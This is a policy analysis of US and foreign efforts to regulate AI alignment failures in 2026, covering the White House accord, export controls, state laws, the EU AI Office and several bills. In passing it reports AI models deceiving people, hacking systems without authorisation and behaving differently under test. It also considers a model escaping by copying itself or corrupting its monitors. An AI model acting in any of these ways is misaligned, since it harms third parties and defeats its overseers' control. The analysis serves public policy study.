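To control alignment failures, an agency needs legal power over developers and a mandate that covers model behavior no one asked for. The strongest federal power now in use gives officials strong authority over developers, but Congress designed it for a different risk.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a change in Washington's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security and trying to override state safety laws. In June, the president signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced ("frontier") models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The order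 asked companies for access up to 30 days before release and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

On June 12 the Commerce Department went beyond requests and used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

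Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and companies that ignore them risk heavy penalties. They suit models that foreigners could misuse but are poorly suited to alignment failures, because a model can deceive its own developer inside an American data centre without anything being exported. The reviews under the June order might cover such behaviour, but outsiders cannot tell. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

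### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. President Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that he formed a task force by that name five days later. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it.

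The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company has promised to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have its independent board members meet to review its compliance.

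The accord is the federal measure that deals most directly with alignment. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to check the alignment of their models so that none of them gets into computer systems in unexpected ways. Claude Mythos 5 got into systems in much this way in July.

But the accord has no legal force, and companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, because the accord sets no date for finishing the audit. Auditors may also start work a month before companies must have standards to audit, and each company will write its own standards. The FTC could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception, as it can with advertising firms that ignore their own opt-outs.

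The task force had no authority of its own to order a company to do anything. Its chairman oversees intelligence agencies, which do not regulate business. No statute created it, so a president could dissolve it as easily as the Interior Department eliminated its offshore safety bureau through a merger.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The federal body with the most experience of testing models is small, and its name has changed with the politics of AI. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A June 2026 bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", with the same initials.

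CAISI tests models that companies agree to share, but it cannot demand access, fine anyone or stop a release. It exists by the Secretary's decision rather than by law, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out. In 2025 Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Tests for these dangers mostly measure what a person could do with a model. They can reveal alignment failures, as the British test did, but finding them is not CAISI's main job.

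### California, New York and Illinois

States regulated AI while the federal government was trying to remove rules that hindered the industry, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

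California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the state cannot block a release.

The Californian law covers some alignment failures. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. The July test of Claude Mythos 5 would probably not have been reportable under either rule, since the model deceived a stranger and injured nobody.

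How much the law achieves depends on officials who are still working out how to apply it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, expects California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. On November 18 the state published recommendations for going further, with state-set baseline standards and an emergency shutdown power. None of this is law yet. The Bureau of AI objects, in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, that deciding what evidence should trigger a shutdown is much harder than drafting the power itself.

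New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess them. The office will be the closest any American state has to a dedicated frontier AI regulator, although its parent department mainly regulates banks and insurers. Like California, New York relies on fines imposed after a violation.

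### Brussels, London and Beijing

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has both the legal power and the remit to oversee AI alignment failures. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

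The preamble to the EU AI Act lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers of AI. In 2025, most leading developers signed a code of practice that requires them to always assess four risks, including loss of control. By the definitions used for the other cases, Europe has gone further towards closing this regulatory gap than any other jurisdiction.

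The Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, even though a model can misbehave while only its developer is using it. The code extends to development, but companies choose whether to sign it. The AI Office also has the task of encouraging European AI, a dual role somewhat like that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power before 1974.

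By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, studies loss of control directly, as in the July test. But it has no statutory power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release, and it works through voluntary agreements. When the July test went wrong, the institute also had to investigate its own exercise, much as the SEC and CFTC investigated the Flash Crash in markets they supervised.

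In China, the Cyberspace Administration has regulated public chatbots and similar services since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering a service that could influence public opinion, and officials can order the company to stop offering it. This gives the state more power over releases than any American agency has by statute, but the assessments mainly cover what a model writes, especially about politics. The 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company uses only internally. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses AI escaping human control, but it is not binding.

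### Proposals for an American regulator

Three bills would now put a regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Other proposals would create a new department or give the work to an industry body.

| Proposal | Who would regulate | Power over a release | Is alignment covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
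| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Commerce Department, with government evaluators inside companies | The Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous | Yes, including unintended actions and human oversight |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department, relying on independent verifiers | A model would need approval before release | Its sponsor cites loss of control over AI agents as a reason to legislate |
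| FRONTIER Act (July text) | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | No prior approval, but the Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, but only severe cases could trigger a suspension |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | New Cabinet-level department | Permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people | The ban would rule out the most extreme cases |
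| Body modelled on FINRA | Industry-funded organisation under a public agency | Depends on the law behind it | Depends on the rules it adopts |

**SAFE AI.** Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19 that proposed civil penalties, an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues judge the draft the strongest of the three.

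Under the draft, government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally as well as before release, closing the gap in the European rules. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would allow it to ban fully automated AI research, in which models improve their successors without people in charge.

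Most of these measures would not begin for 18 months, although the emergency power would start almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, for example, the testing regime might begin in September 2028. By then companies would probably have replaced every model on the market today.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Its licensing system would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. Schiff had explained his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), where he warned that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies.

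The FRONTIER bill, which has the longest public record, began as part of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have established CAISI in law, with $100 million a year for 2027–2029, according to a summary from Trahan's office. It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed but concluded that overriding state laws made it do more harm than good.

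On July 23, seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as a separate bill, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) explicitly includes alignment failures in its definition of catastrophic risk, such as a model "evading control" of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. To meet the definition, the risk must be that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

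The bill would require developers to report a wider range of events than California does. Its four kinds of critical safety incident are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls. Only the second requires harm to have occurred, whereas California requires it for every category except deception. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so officials and courts would have to decide whether the term covers a model that attacks a third party's software during a test.

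The emergency power would also be limited. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. The Secretary would bear the burden of proof at a hearing. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, so a company that defied a 90-day order could owe up to $900 million for one violation. A case like the British one, with no prospect of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, would not justify an order.

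No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to use export controls for this purpose, as Commerce did in June, and would give developers a hearing and an appeal.

The weakest part of the July bill is its provision for a regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Under Secretary's post exists only in a line of the definitions. None of the bill's nine sections sets up or funds an office, yet this official would have 180 days to write three sets of rules and would also license the private organisations that assess the largest developers. An agency with duties and powers but no staff would not fill the regulatory gap in practice.

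In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for rules on containing AI models. He was responding to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan's latest version of the bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

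In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). This would be the most prominent AI regulator of any proposed. The department would have its own budget and a seat in the Cabinet, but the president could fire its head at will. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could also fire whoever ran the bodies in the other bills, so supporters give up little independence by choosing the Commerce Department.

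Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, and the Treasury Department has studied the idea. The SEC oversees FINRA, but no federal agency has similar authority over AI developers, so Congress would first have to create such an agency or expand the powers of an existing one. A body that copied FINRA closely would inspect a developer's safety controls but would not necessarily approve each model.

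**Shutdown bills.** Some legislators would regulate the technology without creating a regulator for it. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy planned a similar bill in September. The ability to shut down a model helps only if someone notices that it is misbehaving and decides to intervene.

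None of these proposals is close to becoming law. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A bipartisan group of senators was preparing its own safety bill (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Within a week, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before November's elections as essentially gone.

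The July FRONTIER bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, which have been at odds over space debris. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as still pending. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

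## Which conditions apply to alignment failures

Of the eight conditions, three apply fully to alignment failures in the United States as of early December 2026, four apply partly and one does not apply. Some of these ratings could change within weeks, so each needs a note on what would change it.

### Many incidents and a worried public

AI has already caused incidents that resemble focusing events. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and a rogue model hacked an Australian government website, according to Orynbayev's *We need a Department of AI* (2026). The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) links such unauthorised cyberattacks to fears that AI could escape human control. The attacks were sudden, widely reported and a sign of worse harm to come, which meets much of Birkland's definition, but no injuries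 have been reported.

Warnings from inside the AI industry, rather than a disaster, alarmed Congress in September. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) described the panic as mostly among Democrats. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for slower development.

The public is worried too. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI and 74% distrust the leaders of AI companies. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites an October Reuters poll in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation of AI. None of the four older gaps has drawn this much attention. Most Americans also want stricter rules on personal data, but data brokers have never been a major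 campaign issue the way AI was in 2026.

Much of this concern is about harms other than misalignment. In the Reuters poll, 84% of voters said AI threatens American workers. In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats are expected to make majority leader in January, named electricity costs from data centres as a priority. Congress could respond to many angry voters with laws on power bills and jobs that have nothing to do with alignment.

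The mark for "no focusing event" is therefore "partly". It would change to "no" if investigators traced deaths, or a long failure of an essential service, to a model acting on its own. If minor incidents continue for years, people may get used to them, and the mark would change to "yes".

The condition that harm is untraceable also partly applies to alignment failures. A patient with a resistant infection cannot name the farm or doctor responsible, but Hugging Face knows whose agents attacked it. Harm from AI is easier to trace because few companies train frontier models, and they usually have logs of what their own services did.

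The difficulty is deciding whether misalignment, misuse or error caused the failure. Suppose that, to meet a sales target, a bank's AI agent moves customers' money without permission. The bank wrote the target, a software firm connected the agent to the accounts, and a developer trained the model. Each can blame the others, and the party with the best evidence may have the most to lose by sharing it.

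In October, Democratic committee leaders in the House asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases where their tools had acted in ways the designers did not intend, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). They had to ask because no federal law requires such reports. The mark would change to "no" if a law gave independent investigators access to the logs, and to "yes" if capable models spread to private computers where nobody keeps logs.

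### Election money and the government as a buyer

A rule on alignment would impose most of its costs on a handful of companies and spread its benefits across the public. The companies can afford to fight it. Groups funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is about 2% of the $3.69 billion in outside spending on House and Senate races reported in *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (Semblen, 2026).

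Most of the money came from two rival networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

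The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records and gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

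They then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's biggest bet on such a race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But elections are the most public use of that money. Lobbyists can still work quietly on the wording of a bill, and a network that mostly backs candidates in safe seats will have allies in Congress whatever voters think of AI.

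The government is also a customer. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Meanwhile the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model. Such a buyer has reason to oppose limits on how it uses a model, but it also has reason to want the model aligned, because an army needs systems that do what its officers intend. The intelligence agencies that buy location data have no comparable reason to want data brokers regulated.

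The lopsided stakes condition gets "partly" because a divided industry and an attentive public have weakened the usual advantage of the few over the many. The mark would change to "no" if both networks backed the same binding bill, and to "yes" if Anthropic and its allies withdrew their support once a bill threatened to delay their own products.

### Many agencies, little power

The condition of split jurisdiction applies to alignment failures. The Commerce Department holds export controls and a testing centre, the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force behind the accord, and several states have their own laws. The June executive order assigned further work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

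The proposed remedies are also divided among agencies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. The Lieu–Moran shutdown bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model turned off. Authority over alignment is split rather than absent because, although no federal body has been given the whole job, each has some power or expertise and can assume that another will use its own. A law that gave one of them the whole job would change this assessment.

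The absorption condition does not apply to alignment failures. President Trump says the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. From the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, also ask why Congress should panic when existing laws are available. People still demand new law despite both arguments.

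The testing centre is too small to take on the risk. Its budget is about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs (Kornbluh 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). The administration chose Chris Fall to run the centre in April, and he left within months. The mark would therefore be "no" even under the stricter test of whether an existing body covers most of the risk.

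Commerce could change that without a new law if its secret reviews turn out to cover loss of control and legislators accept them as enough. Hawley has said he is glad the administration does some informal testing, but he wants a law to guarantee that it continues.

### Promises at home and rivals abroad

The September accord is a voluntary substitute for a law, and Republican leaders have defended the idea behind it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, believes Trump prefers companies to find ways to secure their own systems (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). The mark is "yes" because the accord, rather than a law, is the main federal measure on alignment.

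Embryo research was also marked "yes" but still got a regulator, because the scientists' code prepared the way for a law. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, has suggested something similar for AI, in which companies would work out standards and Congress would write some of them into law. If that happened, the mark for alignment failures would change to "no", but it would stay "yes" if the companies only met their deadlines on paper.

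Cross-border dependence partly applies to alignment failures. An American regulator could not inspect a model in Beijing, even though that model could attack computers in Ohio. Johnson has warned that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. But the six companies that signed the accord are all American, so domestic rules would cover much of frontier AI development. No country has comparable control over antibiotic-resistant microbes.

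Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he would accept a verifiable pause that included China, but he thinks one is unlikely. Meanwhile he wants strong regulation in democracies and chip export controls to slow China down. His plan works only if the American lead is at least as long as the delay that regulation causes. If a Chinese developer caught up, the mark would become "yes". An agreement that both governments could verify would change it to "no". Baird (2026) points out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that China has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI, but Trump said there that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

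### Votes in Congress and tests that do not exist

The "high hurdles" condition applies to alignment failures for two separate reasons. One is President Trump, who called fears about AI safety a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. However, Thune, who has said that guardrails on frontier models make sense, told Kight that Trump was "not really dug in".

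Thune has worked for years on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would require companies to report serious risks but let them choose whether to have models tested before release. Democrats want that testing to be mandatory, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the Commerce Department to be able to make rules. Thune fears that this would give the executive branch too much power.

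When Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, they can hold hearings, compel testimony and attach AI provisions to bills that must pass every year. But overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Republican votes will still matter. Democrats are also divided. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that some wanted compromise and others wanted sweeping regulation.

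The other reason is technical. An inspector can check whether a dead satellite came down within five years, or whether a share traded outside its price band, but no settled test can establish that a model is aligned. A model that misbehaved in 0.3% of tasks would still pass a test of 1,000 tasks about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testers who see no misbehaviour in 1,000 tasks can therefore rule out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 0.3%, a model would misbehave about 3,000 times in a million tasks of ordinary use. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million tasks without misbehaviour.

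Even that calculation depends on a model behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, which is doubtful for models whose output mentions that they are being tested. Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Under the July text of the FRONTIER bill, licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but nobody yet knows how to measure that risk.

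Regulators could avoid part of the problem by regulating containment instead of a model's aims. An inspector can check that a shutdown control works, or that a test environment has no internet connection. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that federal experts define hazard levels for AI, including levels for loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already use a system like this. Such a rule would limit what a misaligned model can do, and no one would have to prove that the model is aligned. If Congress adopted it, the mark would fall to "partly".

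### Comparison with the earlier cases

The table sets these marks beside the average marks of the earlier cases.

| Condition | Alignment failures | Four gaps, average | Six closed cases, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No focusing event | partly (0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Untraceable harm | partly (0.5) | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Lopsided stakes | partly (0.5) | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Split jurisdiction | yes (1) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
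| Absorption | no (0) | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Voluntary substitute | yes (1) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Cross-border dependence | partly (0.5) | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| High hurdles | yes (1) | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Alignment failures are closer to the gaps than to the closed cases, with total differences across the rows of 1.6 and 2.3 respectively. Changing the most debatable mark, "voluntary substitute", to "partly" would not reverse this. However, every gap fully met at least one of three conditions (untraceable harm, absorption and cross-border dependence), and alignment failures fully meet none of them. In that respect they look like a risk that could still get a regulator. Ten cases are too few for either result to support a forecast.

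The length of the wait is even less informative, because it depends on the starting date. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Counting from then, the risk has gone 66 years without a dedicated American regulator, longer than any of the closed cases. The wait is only three years if it began in 2023, when the heads of leading AI companies signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. That is shorter than any of the closed cases, the quickest of which took 12 years.

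### Whether one serious incident would bring a regulator

Many people expect Congress to act once something goes badly wrong. Aviation history supports this expectation, since the collisions of 1956 and 1958 first brought funding to a plan already under way and then sped it up. Several designs for an AI regulator also exist, and the developer of a system involved in an incident could probably be identified. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that legislation is more likely than people expect.

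Baird wants Congress to set up a commission now and give it six months to deliver a first report. Her precedent is the 9/11 Commission, which drew on work a private task force had begun before the commission existed.

The most serious objection is that some failures might leave nobody able to respond. A model that copied itself beyond its developer's reach, or quietly corrupted the systems used to monitor it, would leave no time for hearings. Suppose each year brings a 10% chance of a serious failure people can contain and a 1% chance of one they cannot. The containable failure would come first about ten times in eleven. If its chance were only 3% a year, the containable failure would come first three times in four.

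People can reasonably put more trust in learning from accidents if they expect many small warnings before a large disaster, but not if they think a capable model might hide its aims until it could succeed. Nobody has good estimates of how likely either scenario is. Even after a containable failure, a regulator would take time to start work, and most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

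The other objection is that incidents often lead to patches instead of a new regulator. The Flash Crash led to trading halts and other rules, but no new agency. The comparison is weaker for AI because the SEC could write new rules immediately, while no American agency has similar power over alignment. In this respect AI is more like aviation in 1957. But AI companies can patch their own systems faster than airlines could rebuild air traffic control. A developer can withdraw a model or add a safeguard in days, then argue that the fix makes a law unnecessary.

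The response to the Hugging Face attack fits this pattern so far. A member of Congress pressed for rules on containment, the companies made new promises in the September accord, and Congress passed nothing. The attack was small, so it cannot show how the response would differ if people died. After a larger disaster with a disputed cause, both sides might claim it as evidence, as they did after Three Mile Island. A serious incident would very likely raise the chance of some new regulator, but it would do much less for alignment if people remembered it as a hacking attack.

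### Whether industry support makes this case different

*Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for "pacing" AI development in September. Baird finds it abnormal for an industry to warn that its own products could be catastrophic, and thinks this should end the debate over whether government needs to act. Airlines, nuclear utilities, embryo researchers and Philip Morris all came to favour a regulator, so the developers' position is less unusual than she suggests. Each of those industries and groups got one, and if that pattern holds, the support of several leading developers is among the best signs that AI will too.

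But a company can support regulation and still want very little of it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that by early September the White House was considering two designs, a body modelled on FINRA and a voluntary ratings scheme like the one for films. The industry would run either one.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had raised concerns about a national regulator with Trump in mid-August. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Trump called Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg argued for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask him to drop the plan. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House, wrote in a short post that Zuckerberg had drafted the September accord and circulated it himself, but Khanna gave no evidence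 (Khanna, 2026).

Critics also doubt the motives of those who ask for rules. Wimbish and Dayen suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, argues that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them.

Selfish motives do not rule out binding regulation. Philip Morris had them, and the FDA still got binding power over cigarettes. What companies will accept at their own expense is better evidence. Public First spent about $15 million to help the co-author of a binding state law, which counts in Anthropic's favour. OpenAI's record is mixed, because its chief executive called for pacing while its president funded the network that wants light regulation. Both companies signed an accord that carries no penalties.

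Industry support therefore makes some regulator more likely, but is a poor guide to how strong that regulator would be. Developers have rarely had to say whether they would let an official block one of their releases. The SAFE AI draft and the MONITOR Act would both allow this, which will make the question harder to avoid in 2027.

### Three possible outcomes

The most complete outcome is a regulator whose duties include alignment. Legislators in both parties have already addressed loss of control in their bills, and the industry is less united against these bills than oil companies or lenders were against their regulators. Some new members of Congress campaigned for an agency. Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent one, and Adam Hamilton of Kansas wants one modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Sanders–Casar bill goes furthest and would require government permits for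 work on advanced AI (Wilkins 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

An early sign that alignment failures might get a dedicated regulator would be a bill that came out of committee with loss of control still in its definitions, covered models that companies use only internally, and funded staff who could read the logs. Another would be Thune and the Democrats agreeing on compulsory testing. Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. It would reduce the kind of rivalry between committees that has held up a decision on space debris.

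Congress might instead create an AI regulator that deals only with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Officials already understand these dangers, can test for them by checking what a model helps a person do, and can describe the attackers. In November, for example, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that its staff had got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. The June order concentrated on cybersecurity, and the current use of export controls also suggests a focus on misuse.

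Such a body would catch some alignment failures, such as a model hacking a stranger's computer without being asked to. It would miss a model that deceived its developer or sabotaged safety research without breaking into anything. People could also easily mistake it for a complete solution, which could change absorption from "no" to "yes" and leave the rest of the risk without a regulator for a long time. Early signs of this would be a bill that dropped its provisions on loss of control to win votes, a staff drawn mainly from the security agencies, and tests that measured only what a model knows.

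The remaining possibility is a lasting patchwork of state laws, export controls, European rules and company promises. It needs no new votes in Congress, and Trump can veto a bill to replace it until January 2029. It also lets states try different rules, companies may follow the strictest one everywhere to save trouble, and one regulator's mistakes do not bind the whole country. But no one is responsible for noticing a failure that none of these rules cover.

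Without a serious incident, the patchwork looks the most likely of the three for the next two years, because it is already in place and the other two need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. The accord's first deadlines, on December 31 and January 31, will provide early evidence. If the companies sign contracts with auditors and publish little else, and if the new Congress spends its first months on electricity bills, the patchwork will probably last.
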